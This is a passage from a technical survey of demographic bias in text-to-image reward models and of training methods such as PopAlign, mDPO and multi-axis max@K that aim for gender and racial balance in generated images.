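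$$s=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{race}+\beta_2\,\text{gender}+\beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender})+\epsilon$$

The scores $s$ were rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that results from different reward models are comparable. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the gap between the average scores for women and men. If it were −0.4 for "a photo of a pilot", images of women would score 0.4 standard deviations below matched images of men. $\beta_3$ shows whether the gender gap differs between races, for example, whether it is wider among Black subjects than White ones.

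Abdel Magid and colleagues found consistent gaps. If the scores measured only image quality, all three coefficients would be close to zero, apart from the effects of small differences such as earrings or backgrounds. On average across reward models, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named occupations. The gaps were smaller in the collection that shows people in uniforms and workplaces. A plausible reason is that an image of only a face gives the reward model little besides demographic traits to connect with the word "pilot".

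The gender gaps also tended to follow US employment statistics. Images of men scored higher for majority-male occupations, and images of women scored higher for many majority-female ones. However, images of men also scored higher for a substantial number of majority-female occupations, while images of women did not score higher for majority-male ones.

Even if such scores reflect real-world statistics, the image model would not reproduce those statistics, because training amplifies score gaps. Suppose men make up 60 per cent of an occupation and of the reference model's images of it, and the reward model has learned that an image of a man should beat one of a woman 60 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal model would draw men 98.9 per cent of the time.

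Abdel Magid and colleagues also ranked the matched images within each set and averaged the ranks by race. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest", so these two reward models seem to score White faces higher regardless of the text. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether an image shows the text. It ranked White subjects above Black subjects for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones, which looks more like a stereotype that links race to character.

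The ranking for HPS conflicts with that of Cai and colleagues. They used FLUX to generate 100 images for each combination of action and ethnicity, and scored them against prompts that mentioned only "a person". Images of white people scored lowest of the seven ethnic groups under HPS v2.0 and below average under HPS v2.1. The matched collections control more closely for pose and setting, while Cai and colleagues tested more varied scenes and longer prompts. Together, the audits suggest that a reward model's racial ranking depends heavily on the test images and prompts, so neither ranking should count as a fixed property of HPS.

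### Sexualisation under optimisation

A reward model's bias matters most when developers use it to change what a generator produces. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this with ReNO, a method that searches for better starting noise and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. They applied it to SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a fast version of PixArt-α, all of which turn noise into an image in a single step. Each update follows the gradient of the reward back to the starting noise $\varepsilon$:

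$$\varepsilon\;\leftarrow\;\varepsilon+\eta\,\nabla_{\varepsilon}\Big[K(\varepsilon)+\lambda\,r\big(c,G(\varepsilon,c)\big)\Big]$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $c$ the prompt, $\eta$ the step size and $K$ a regularisation term. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the reward influences the search. After 100 updates, the generator produces a higher-reward image from the same prompt.

The prompts for the sexualisation test asked for full-body photographs of women and men, many of them in everyday situations such as holding a book or eating pizza. A classifier sorted the images into four levels of sexual or otherwise sensitive content, and any image above the lowest level counted as flagged. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male ones. Exposed skin, as a share of the visible person, rose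 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male ones. PickScore produced the largest increases overall, but ImageReward and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor led to similar gender gaps in flagged images on SD-Turbo.

The classifier is itself biased and may flag women more readily than men for similar clothing. But the experiment compares images before and after optimisation, so a constant tendency to flag women would largely cancel out. The skin measurement, which does not use the classifier, also shows a change in the same direction. The cause of the effect is less clear. An earlier audit found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's training data. Such content may have contributed, but the experiment does not test this.

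The study includes a control reward that depends only on fine image detail. Abdel Magid and colleagues say in one place that it increases this detail, but the formula in their supplement rewards removing it. Either way, the control is useful for checking what the search does without a learned reward, though it may still favour some visual features over others.

### Faces that turn White

The second optimisation experiment tested whether a person's apparent race or gender changes when the prompt specifies neither. Generators rarely draw, for example, a Black female doctor for the prompt "a photo of a doctor", so the researchers first had to find starting noise that produced such images. They used FLUX.1-dev to generate three reference images for each of 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation. They then adjusted the noise to make the generator's image resemble the references, as measured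 by CLIP, first for 200 steps with the gender in the prompt and then for another 200 without it.

ReNO then optimised this noise for each reward. To classify the images generated before and after optimisation, the researchers calculated an average CLIP embedding for each of eight groups of real people, defined by self-reported race and gender. They assigned each image to the group with the most similar average.

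HPS had the largest effect on racial classification. After optimisation with HPS, the classifier placed 89.2 per cent of the images it had first labelled non-White in the White group, compared with 76.1 per cent for ImageReward and 36.2 per cent for CLIP. Images first labelled White almost always stayed White. More than 39 per cent of female subjects were reclassified as male under ImageReward, and more than 26 per cent under CLIP.

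These percentages do not predict what a fine-tuned model would generate. ReNO optimises each image separately and can only find images the generator could already produce. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights for all prompts, often with a KL penalty. The reward weights ranged from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS, which partly compensates for the different scales of their scores but makes the effect sizes hard to compare.

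The race classifier, which also uses CLIP, is a further weakness. HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, and the search for starting noise used a CLIP network too, so the same kind of features shaped the starting images, the reward and the measurement. Some starting images may have matched a group more clearly in CLIP's features than they would have to a person. Abdel Magid and colleagues considered classifying skin tone instead but rejected it because lighting affected the results too much. They do not report how often human viewers agree with the CLIP labels.

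The researchers also reversed the reward, searching for noise that would lower the score, to test whether the images were merely drifting back to the generator's default, which is often a White person. Noise specially searched to produce an unusual doctor may be fragile, so almost any change to it could restore that default. Such drift should have made subjects White in the reversed runs too, but Black, Latino and Asian subjects mostly kept their classification, and under HPS and ImageReward more images of other groups became Black.

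The direction of the change therefore depends on the reward, so simple drift cannot explain it. The reversed runs do not rule out an effect of image quality. The searched images may look slightly unnatural, and a higher reward could favour whatever the generator draws most cleanly, which happens to be White people. This is less likely to be the full explanation because HPS and ImageReward also ranked White subjects highest on matched images, which involved no search for noise.

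### Evidence from fine-tuned models

Mannering and colleagues provide some evidence that similar changes occur when training alters a generator's weights. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its HPS v2.1 score and a smaller face generator to raise its PickScore. Over three rounds of training, the predicted attractiveness of the faces rose in both models. In the smaller model, faces also became younger and more feminine, and a classifier labelled many faces White that it had labelled non-White before training. This classifier was not based on CLIP, so the result usefully complements the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues. However, the smaller model was trained only on celebrity faces, which makes it very different from a general image model.

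They also used ReNO with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". On PixArt-α, optimising for HPS v2.1 raised the average predicted attractiveness from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPS score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though the images contradicted the prompt. In a smaller test with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. In the occupation test, optimising for ImageReward had shifted many images of women towards men, so the direction of a gender shift varies with the reward model and the prompts.

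Cai and colleagues traced bias from image reward models into video generators, which commonly use these models to score individual frames. They tuned the same video model separately with HPS v2.0, HPS v2.1 and PickScore, so differences in the results should come mainly from the reward. They also trained two artificial reward models on 2.94 million image pairs each, one with the man always preferred and the other with the woman always preferred. Three vision-language models labelled the people in the videos, and their combined labels correlated with human judgements at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

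The table converts the published bias scores into shares of videos. The gender prompts named an ethnicity but not a gender, and the ethnicity prompts named neither. The reward gap is the average standardised score for men minus the average for women.

| Reward used in tuning | Reward gap, men minus women | Videos showing men | Videos showing White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 89% |
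| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% |
| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% |
| Artificial, men always win | +1.53 | 98% | – |
| Artificial, women always win | −0.74 | 65% | – |

The artificial rewards give the clearest evidence that gender bias in labels can pass to the generator. Reversing the labels changed the share of men from 98 to 65 per cent. The evidence from HPS v2.0 is consistent with this, since its raters chose men more often, it scores men higher, and the tuned model generates more men.

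But the size of a reward model's bias does not predict the size of the shift. HPS v2.1 favours women by only 0.10 standard deviations, about as much as the original CLIP does, yet it reduced the share of men more than a reward model trained to always choose women. Features that often accompany women in images, such as softer lighting, might explain this, but the study did not test such causes. Nor does HPS v2.1 push every video model towards women. The share of men rose from 88 to 92 per cent in T2V-Turbo, a published model whose developers combined HPS v2.1 with two rewards that compare video and text.

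After tuning with HPS v2.1, the share of White people rose from 89 to 93 per cent, but Cai and colleagues interpret their ethnicity scores as showing better balance. Each score is a group's actual share minus an even share, and the published scores add up to zero only if the even share counts just the groups that appeared. Four groups appeared before tuning, so the even share was 25 per cent and the White score was 0.64. Only two appeared after tuning, which raised the even share to 50 per cent and lowered the White score to 0.43. The two groups that disappeared had accounted for about 12 of 420 videos, so chance may explain part of the change.

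Tuning also made each person's apparent gender more stable. With HPS v2.0, the gender label stayed the same across all 16 sampled frames in 98.3 per cent of videos, up from 88.5 per cent. This is a technical improvement, but it also removes inconsistencies that might have alerted viewers to an arbitrary default.

### What better labels can fix

Developers could reduce the bias in single comparisons by asking raters about fidelity instead of personal taste, or by adding pairs in which equally good images show different people. They could also correct the reward model's scores afterward. Mannering and colleagues fitted a correction that subtracts an amount proportional to a face's predicted attractiveness. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 scores from 0.33 to 0.09. Such a correction depends on how a second network rates attractiveness,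 and it should not apply when a user asks for an attractive face.

Even perfectly fair scores would not correct a population bias, because the KL penalty preserves the reference model's imbalances. If a model draws nine male doctors for every female doctor, 81 per cent of random pairs contain two men, and a rater who sees two good portraits of male doctors can only choose one of them.

Raters who want balance could choose women more often in the mixed pairs. If they always chose women, a Bradley–Terry model would keep widening the score gap, and the optimal model would approach drawing only women. An even split needs a gap of $\beta\ln 9$, which is 0.22 when β is 0.1, so women would have to win 55.5 per cent of the mixed comparisons. If a developer then halved the KL penalty β without changing the votes, the same score gap would produce nine women for every man. To aim for an even split by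 comparing one pair at a time, raters would have to know both the model's current balance and the strength of its KL penalty.

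## Preferences between sets of images: PopAlign

Population bias appears only across a set of images, so raters can see it when they compare whole sets. Li, Singh and Grover (2024), in *PopAlign*, built a training method on this idea. When they generated 100 images with SDXL for the prompt "doctor", only six showed women, and none did for "engineer".

### Why equal rewards leave the odds at 94:6

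If raters value equally good images of female and male doctors equally, the KL penalty preserves SDXL's imbalance, as in the earlier nine-to-one example. At the optimum, the odds of drawing a woman are

$$\frac{p^*(\text{woman})}{p^*(\text{man})}=\frac{6}{94}\;e^{(r_{\text{woman}}-r_{\text{man}})/\beta}$$

With equal rewards the odds stay at 6 to 94. An even split needs a reward gap of

$$r_{\text{woman}}-r_{\text{man}}=\beta\ln\frac{94}{6}\approx2.75\,\beta$$

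At β = 1, images of women would have to win 94 per cent of comparisons with images of men. Raters who value both equally would choose women half the time, so the reward model would have to learn a preference that those raters do not hold.

A fixed bonus for images of women would not work either, because the necessary reward gap depends on the prompt. The gap must be 0.85β in favour of women if a model draws 70 men for every 30 women, but 1.39β in favour of men if it draws 80 women for every 20 men. Even for "doctor" the figure is uncertain, since six women in 100 images are compatible with a true share of about 3 to 12 per cent. And if SDXL had no chance of drawing a female engineer, no finite gap would help, because the optimum only rescales the probabilities of images the reference model can already draw.

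### From sets to single images

PopAlign begins with the Bradley–Terry model but gives the score to a set $X$ of $N$ images:

$$P(X^w\succ X^l\mid c)=\sigma\big(r(c,X^w)-r(c,X^l)\big)$$

In principle this score can express any preference about the set, including a preference for two women and two men over four of either. Li and colleagues then repeat the DPO derivation with sets in place of images, which gives the loss

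$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{set}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(X^w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(X^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(X^l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(X^l\mid c)}\right)$$

An image model draws each image independently, so the probability of a set is the product of the probabilities of its images, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If $\hat r(x)=\beta\log\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)$ is the implicit reward of one image, the loss becomes

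$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{set}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat r(x_i^w)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat r(x_i^l)\Big)$$

Computing this loss would require processing all $2N$ images together. Jensen's inequality provides a cheaper upper bound. The difference between the two sums is the average of $N$ times each individual difference, so

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{set}}\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\sigma\Big(N\big[\hat r(x_i^w)-\hat r(x_i^l)\big]\Big)$$

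Applying the inequality again separates the two images in each pair. For any number $\mu$,

$$-\log\sigma\Big(N\big[\hat r(x^w)-\hat r(x^l)\big]\Big)\le\tfrac12\Big[-\log\sigma\big(2N[\hat r(x^w)-\mu]\big)-\log\sigma\big(2N[\mu-\hat r(x^l)]\big)\Big]$$

The paper's appendix prints the sign of this last step the wrong way round, but the bound itself is sound. PopAlign also replaces the implicit reward with the denoising-error term $s_\theta$ at one random noise level, as Diffusion-DPO does. The final loss for a single image is

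$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{PopAlign}}=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(\gamma\,\beta'\,[s_\theta(x)-\mu]\big)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$ is +1 for an image from a winning set and −1 for an image from a losing set, and $\beta'$ absorbs the constants. Training raises the score of the first kind of image and lowers the score of the second.

Any $\mu$ gives a valid bound, but training is sensitive to the choice. Li and colleagues use the midpoint between the average scores of the winning and losing images. When they moved $\mu$ halfway from the midpoint towards the losing average, training diverged. When they moved it the same distance towards the winning average, the social balance improved slightly but the HPS v2 score fell from 25.9 to 23.7.

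### What an additive score cannot express

The derivation has a problem that Li and colleagues do not discuss. The explanations here of the problem and of why the method can work anyway are inferred from their formulas.

When a set's score is the sum of its images' scores, a balanced set cannot score higher than every unbalanced set. Suppose each image of a man has an implicit reward of 0 and each image of a woman has 0.5. The table compares the resulting scores for sets of four with those that a rater who wanted balance might give.

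| Women in a set of four | Score from a rater who wants balance | Sum of image scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.0 |

The sum changes by the same amount with each additional woman, so a set of only women or only men always has the highest score. The balanced set matches that score only if images of women and men score the same, in which case all five sets tie.

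The mismatch arises because DPO assumes that the trained model can reach the optimal distribution. If raters strongly preferred mixed pairs, almost every pair drawn from the optimal distribution would show one woman and one man. Producing mixed pairs that often requires the second image to depend on the first. A model that generates each image independently, with a share $p$ of women, produces a mixed pair with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half.

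Reinforcement learning on a set-level score does not have this problem. If each mixed pair earns a bonus, the average bonus is proportional to $2p(1-p)$, which is highest at an even split. A model that draws images independently can therefore learn balance from a reward for whole sets. Methods such as max@K also reward sets directly. PopAlign loses the ability to learn balance when it replaces the set's reward with a sum of log ratios.

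PopAlign can still reduce the skew because of how Li and colleagues made the winning and losing sets. They generated the winning set by adding identities to the prompt, such as "female engineer" or "Asian male engineer", and the losing set from the plain prompt. During training, every image had the plain prompt as its caption. Generating many sets from the plain prompt and picking the balanced ones would have been impractical. If six per cent of generated doctors are women, a set of ten contains between four and six women only about once in 500 tries.

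Suppose half the winning images for "doctor" show women, compared with 6 per cent of the losing images. If we draw one image at random from each set, the winner is a woman and the loser a man in 47 per cent of draws. The reverse happens in 3 per cent, and the two images show the same gender in the rest. Women therefore win 94 per cent of the mixed pairs, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives them a lead of

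$$\ln\frac{47}{3}=\ln\frac{94}{6}\approx2.75$$

This is exactly the gap that an even split requires at β = 1, so the data contain the necessary preference for women even though no rater expressed it. The gap also depends on the prompt. It shrinks to 0.85 if the reference model already draws 30 per cent women, and it favours men if the model draws mostly women. Separating the pairs with $\mu$ changes the result only slightly. The sample images in the paper fit this account, since PopAlign reduced the skew both for prompts that had produced mostly women and for those that had produced mostly men.

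But balance is not a fixed point of the method. The table shows the share of women at the optimum for other values of β, where β multiplies the log ratio of a single image.

| β | Women among "doctor" images at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 11% |

In practice, training stops well before the optimum, and the β in PopAlign's experiments multiplies denoising errors, so its values are on a different scale. Its effect is still in the same direction. When Li and colleagues raised β from 1,000 to 5,000, image quality improved but the social skew grew. They chose 5,000 and advise users to adjust β according to how much they value image quality and reducing the skew.

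### The same sets, used as ordinary pairs

If the reduction in skew comes mostly from the data, ordinary DPO on single pairs taken from the same balanced sets should also reduce it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*. They developed their method, mDPO, independently of PopAlign. It averages the implicit rewards in each set instead of adding them, so set size does not change the scale of the loss.

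They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on images of 40 occupations and tested it on ten others. Each winning set had six images, one for every combination of two genders and three racial groups, and the losing images came from the original model. To measure the result, they used the Simpson index,

$$D=1-\sum_i\Big(\frac{n_i}{n}\Big)^2$$

where $n_i$ is the number of images in category $i$ and $n$ is the total. The index is the chance that two images drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different categories. Its maximum is 0.5 for two equally common genders and 0.667 for three equally common racial groups. The last column converts the gender index into the share of the rarer gender, as if every occupation were equally skewed.

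| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender index | Race index | Rarer gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.124 | 6% |
| Fine-tuning on the winning images | 0.318 | 0.454 | 20% |
| DPO on single pairs | 0.283 | 0.447 | 17% |
| mDPO on sets of six | 0.353 | 0.516 | 23% |

DPO on single pairs achieved 71 per cent of mDPO's improvement in the gender index and 82 per cent of its improvement in the race index. Plain fine-tuning on the winning images, which uses no comparisons, did slightly better than single-pair DPO. So most of the benefit came from putting balanced images into the training data, and comparing sets added less.

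That smaller amount may come from averaging, which makes each comparison less noisy. In a test with language models, Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to produce random whole numbers within a given range. The correct distribution is known in this task, since every number should be equally likely. On 99 per cent of test prompts, DPO on single numbers gave a more even spread than plain fine-tuning, and on 80 per cent, mDPO gave a more even spread than DPO. In instruction following, however, the advantage of larger sets disappeared once GPT-4o had labelled each comparison, which removed most of the labelling errors.

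### Results on SDXL

For PopAlign's main experiment, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write 300 prompts that named no gender or race, such as one about a botanist cataloguing plants in a forest. They generated 100 images from each neutral prompt and 10 from each version with an identity added. They used a face detector and a classifier to check that the images showed the intended identities, and dropped unclear cases. Many pictures of astronauts failed because a helmet hid the face. Training took 750 steps on four graphics cards.

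The test used 100 new hand-written prompts with 100 images each. For every image, a classifier estimated the probability of each gender and race, and the fairness discrepancy measured how far the average of these probabilities lay from the ideal distribution:

$$f=\Big\|\,\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ideal}}\big[p(u\mid x)\big]-\mathbb E_{\theta}\big[p(u\mid x)\big]\Big\|_2$$

Here $u$ is gender or race, and lower values are better. SDXL-DPO is SDXL fine-tuned with Diffusion-DPO. CADS adds noise to the encoded prompt during generation, which improves variety without further training.

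| Model | Gender discrepancy | Race discrepancy | HPS v2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.417 | 0.666 | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| SDXL fine-tuned on winning images | 0.307 | 0.471 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| SDXL with CADS | 0.334 | 0.641 | 21.5 | 26.3 |
| SDXL with PopAlign | 0.184 | 0.258 | 25.9 | 28.2 |
| SDXL-DPO | 0.294 | 0.642 | 34.6 | 31.5 |
| SDXL-DPO with PopAlign | 0.189 | 0.331 | 33.2 | 31.4 |

If the ideal is an even split, a gender discrepancy of 0.417 means that about 79 per cent of images show one gender, and 0.184 means about 63 per cent. For race, if one of the six groups dominates and the other five are equally common, the dominant group's share would fall from 77 to 40 per cent. PopAlign therefore removed more than half of the measured skew, but one gender still had a clear majority.

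Fine-tuning on the winning images reduced the skew less than PopAlign did and lowered both quality scores. A small simulation in the paper suggests why. Li and colleagues started with a mixture of three bell curves. A common one and a rare one represented over-represented and under-represented groups, and one between them represented unrelated subjects such as trees. The training data covered only the common and rare curves. Fine-tuning balanced those two but lost the middle one, while PopAlign balanced them and kept it. PopAlign uses the losing examples and the reference model to determine what to change, whereas fine-tuning only copies its training examples.

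PopAlign largely preserved image quality on the simple prompts in the table. On prompts from Pick-a-Pic, written by ordinary users, it left PickScore at 21.9 but lowered HPS from 36.2 to 35.4 and CLIP from 32.8 to 32.3. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for those two scores do not overlap, so there was probably a small loss. PopAlign also did little to override explicit requests. When a prompt specified an identity, the classifier found the right gender and race in 98.0 per cent of PopAlign's images, compared with 99.8 per cent for the original model and 95.1 per cent for the fine-tuned one.

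Pairwise training does not always worsen social balance. SDXL-DPO had a gender discrepancy of 0.294, well below SDXL's 0.417, although its race discrepancy barely changed. The experiment does not show why gender balance improved, but SDXL-DPO's training data, from Pick-a-Pic, may have mildly favoured images of women. Cai and colleagues found weak evidence of such a preference, which would move a model that draws mostly men towards balance.

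Li and colleagues also asked people to compare SDXL with PopAlign. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw each pair of five-image sets and chose which set was "more diverse and fair" in its representation of identity and which had better images. They generally judged PopAlign fairer and the two models about equal in quality. These judgements are important support because the automatic measure depends on a classifier much like the one that filtered the training data. But Li and colleagues also told workers to consider colour and subject matter, so workers could have counted a more colourful set as more diverse.

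Five images are also too few to show reliably which model is more skewed. If every prompt had the average gender skew in the table, PopAlign's set would be closer to an even split than SDXL's in about 50 per cent of comparisons, equally close in 33 per cent and further away in 17 per cent. Even raters who judged only gender, and did so without error, would often prefer the more skewed model's set.

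### People choosing between sets

PopAlign describes its data as preferences between populations, but the researchers decided in advance that sets made from identity-specific prompts should win, without asking anyone to choose between sets. They outline an alternative in which a person starts with a set of images, replaces one at a time, and keeps each replacement that makes the set fairer, but they considered it too expensive to carry out.

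Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024), in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, collected choices between sets of images. Annotators imagined that they needed a picture for a presentation and saw two grids of eight images, with each grid attributed to a different "designer". They used a five-point scale, which included a tie, to indicate which grid they would rather show their colleagues. Three annotators judged each pair of grids, which produced 13,500 judgements across three image models and 1,500 prompts.

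The table shows their agreement, measured by Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The middle columns give κ first for the full scale and then for only the direction of the choice.

| Source of the prompts | κ, five levels | κ, direction only | All three agree on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short photo captions | 0.57 | 0.56 | 63.5% |
| Long photo descriptions | 0.58 | 0.62 | 68.6% |
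| Users of an image generator | 0.33 | 0.41 | 45.8% |

People can compare sets of images with moderate consistency, but they agree least on the prompts that users write. These prompts more often ask for a style or a mood, so judgments may depend more on personal taste.

People also did not simply choose the more varied images. Arabzadeh and colleagues calculated the average similarity between the images in each grid and predicted that people would choose the more varied grid. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the prediction was right only 42 to 53 per cent of the time, depending on the models and prompts, and its agreement with the choices was never statistically significant. Measures that combined relevance to the prompt with novelty did better, reaching 63 per cent at best, on users' prompts. Variety is of little use in a presentation if the images are poor. Training on such choices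 would mostly teach a model to draw relevant images, and might do little for gender balance unless annotators were asked about it.

In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a narrower question, collecting 24,591 judgements of which set of images was more diverse. They first tested the question on sets where they knew the answer. One set might vary in the feature of interest, such as the material of a chair, while another varied only in something else.

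| Question put to expert annotators | Correct, sets of four | Correct, sets of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Which set is more diverse in a named attribute? | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| The same, after counting the variants in each set | – | 77.9% |

The annotators did no better than chance when no attribute was named. Naming one helped a great deal with four images but much less with eight, until annotators also had to count. Large sets are statistically less noisy, but people find them harder to judge.

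With the final version of the question, Krippendorff's α, another measure of agreement, was above 0.8 in every comparison of image models. This is not directly comparable with Fleiss' κ, but it suggests that people can agree closely on variety when they know which kind to look for. The attributes in this study, such as the colour of an apple or the species of a tree, are also less contested than race or gender. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest using the method for demographic variety, where it could replace automatic classifiers, but have not yet done so.

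The most recent collection lets users name the attribute themselves. *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) had 58 people generate images, look at the results and write down what they wanted to vary, which gave 405 prompt-request pairs. Other people then saw two sets of four images and scored each set from 1 to 10 on how much it varied in the requested way and how well it matched the prompt. Three people rated each pair of sets, for about 2,400 ratings.

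T-DIG uses a language model to write four prompts, one for each image, and leaves the image model unchanged. Because the language model writes the prompts together, the prompts can specify two women and two men every time, which an image model that generates each image independently cannot guarantee. Raters judged T-DIG's sets more varied than those of each alternative in 64 to 96 per cent of comparisons. They judged T-DIG's sets both more varied and at least as faithful to the prompt in 57 to 83 per cent of comparisons with sets generated from the same prompt with different noise.

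Like DeepMind's ratings, these measure how varied a set is, not whether people prefer it. None of the three teams trained an image model on its human judgements. The central step in PopAlign's argument, learning a social balance from people's choices between sets, has therefore not yet been tested directly.

### Which distribution should the model aim for?

Such a test would need a target, and people disagree about what it should be. PopAlign treats equal shares as fair, both across two genders and across six racial groups. These categories came with the classifier, and they exclude non-binary people and many ethnic groups. They also describe how someone looks in a picture rather than how that person identifies, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

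An equal share is also only one possible target. A developer might instead want images of an occupation to reflect its current workforce, the population of the user's country, or that of the world. The method can aim for any of these if the winning sets contain the corresponding proportions. For a target of 30 per cent women among doctors, the reward gap that corrects SDXL's 94:6 falls from 2.75β to

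$$\beta\left(\ln\frac{30}{70}+\ln\frac{94}{6}\right)\approx1.90\,\beta$$

The same mathematics applies to both targets, so the choice between them has to be made on other grounds. Images that match the workforce don't misrepresent it, but they reproduce its imbalances. Equal shares counter the impression that doctors are men but may misinform a user who wants to know who works in a profession today.

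The answer can also depend on the prompt. Li and colleagues give the example of "the president of the United States". One could argue that pictures should not reserve a democratic office for men, or that showing a woman is historically inaccurate because no woman had been president when the paper was written. Adding "in the 1800s" makes the case for a historically accurate picture much stronger. Li and colleagues left such prompts out of their experiments, so PopAlign does not show how a model should distinguish an open description from a factual one.

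Users also want different things. When Khanuja and colleagues showed participants images for a prompt about people sitting at a table with laptops and books, one participant wanted to vary the people's ethnicity, another wanted them to do different things, and a third asked for different laptops and camera angles. Letting users choose would respect these differences, but it would not change the default for users who don't ask, so the developer would still have to decide what the model draws when the prompt says only "a doctor". It would also let users request stereotyped depictions, a risk that Khanuja and colleagues mention.

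## Rewarding variety directly: multi-axis max@K and DRIFT

A developer who wants varied images can reward variety directly. But variety is a property of a set of images, and GRPO needs a separate reward for each image. Several methods from 2026 therefore divide the credit for variety among the images. Some reward an image for adding an attribute that the rest of the set lacks, and others reward it for looking different from the rest.

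### Credit for adding something new

The method of Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, starts from a fixed list of attributes, or axes. For perceived gender, the axes are "man" and "woman". A classifier gives each image $x$ a score $r_d(x)$ between 0 and 1 on every axis $d$. The score of a set of $k$ images is the sum of the best scores on each axis:

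$$G=\sum_d\max_{i}\,r_d(x_i)$$

Taking the maximum before adding lets different images supply different attributes. If each image's scores were added first, every portrait would get the same total, because its probabilities for "man" and "woman" always add up to 1.

An image's credit is the amount by which the set's score would fall without it. On each axis, this is the image's lead over the runner-up, or zero if another image scores higher:

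$$A_i^d=\max\Big(0,\;r_d(x_i)-\max_{j\ne i}r_d(x_j)\Big)$$

Suppose a model generates four portraits for the prompt "a doctor", and three of them show similar men.

| Portrait | "Man" score | "Woman" score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a man | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2, a woman | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 3, a man | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 4, a man | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |

The set scores 0.90 + 0.80, or 1.70. Without portrait 4 it would still score 1.70, so portrait 4 gets no credit, however good it is as a picture. Without the woman, the set would score only 1.05, so she gets a credit of 0.65. If portrait 4 had instead shown a second woman with a score of 0.78, the first woman's credit would have fallen to 0.02.

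In practice, the method generates 16 images per prompt and averages each image's credit over many smaller sets. It then subtracts a baseline and divides the result on each axis by its standard deviation, which reintroduces GRPO's problem of enlarging trivial differences. With sets of two, portrait 1 of the four portraits gets an advantage of +0.97 and the woman gets +0.86, so a lead of 0.02 among the men counts for slightly more than being the only woman. The update still favours women overall, because the three men's advantages add up to −0.86, but which man it favours is almost arbitrary.

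If every image clearly belongs to one category, and category $d$ makes up a share $q_d$ of the outputs, the expected score of a set is

$$\mathbb E[G]=\sum_d\big[1-(1-q_d)^k\big]$$

Onoda and colleagues prove that, for any $k$ above 1, this is largest when all categories are equally common. If a model draws 6 per cent of doctors as women and images are scored in sets of two, a small increase in the share of women is worth about 16 times as much as the same increase in the share of men. The advantage shrinks as the shares become more equal, and it reverses if women become the majority.

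Weakening the KL penalty therefore brings the model closer to balance, whereas with an ordinary preference score it brings the model closer to collapse. If the model starts at 6 per cent women, the optimum for sets of two has 44 per cent women at β = 0.1 and 49 per cent at β = 0.01. Consistent with this, removing the penalty in the published ablation slightly improved racial balance and left image-quality scores almost unchanged, though each setting had only one run.

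The first test on images used seven colour axes, such as red, warm and dark, computed from the pixels. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generated 12 images per prompt, and the researchers took the best score on each axis and averaged them. This average rose from 0.236 to 0.370, while GRPO with the same scores but no comparison across the set ended at 0.227.

### Balance across occupations and within them

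The main experiment trained the same model on 1,080 prompts for the face of "a person", with five perceived racial categories as the axes. The test used 200 occupation prompts with 16 images each. The researchers measured overall balance with the Fairness Score,

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_d|p_d-1/D|}{2(1-1/D)}$$

where $p_d$ is the share of category $d$ among all the images and $D$ is the number of categories. It is 1 for equal shares and 0 if every image falls into one category.

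CLIP supplied the training scores, so the more informative results come from two classifiers that training did not use: FairFace, a network for recognising face attributes, and a vision-language model. Among the alternatives, FairImagen and Weak Guidance change how images are generated without training the model. The version of GRPO labelled "category counts" gives higher rewards to images from categories that are rare in their group.

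| Method | Fairness, FairFace | Fairness, vision-language model | PickScore | Match with prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.494 | 0.286 | 0.784 | 0.222 |
| FairImagen | 0.516 | 0.320 | 0.731 | 0.152 |
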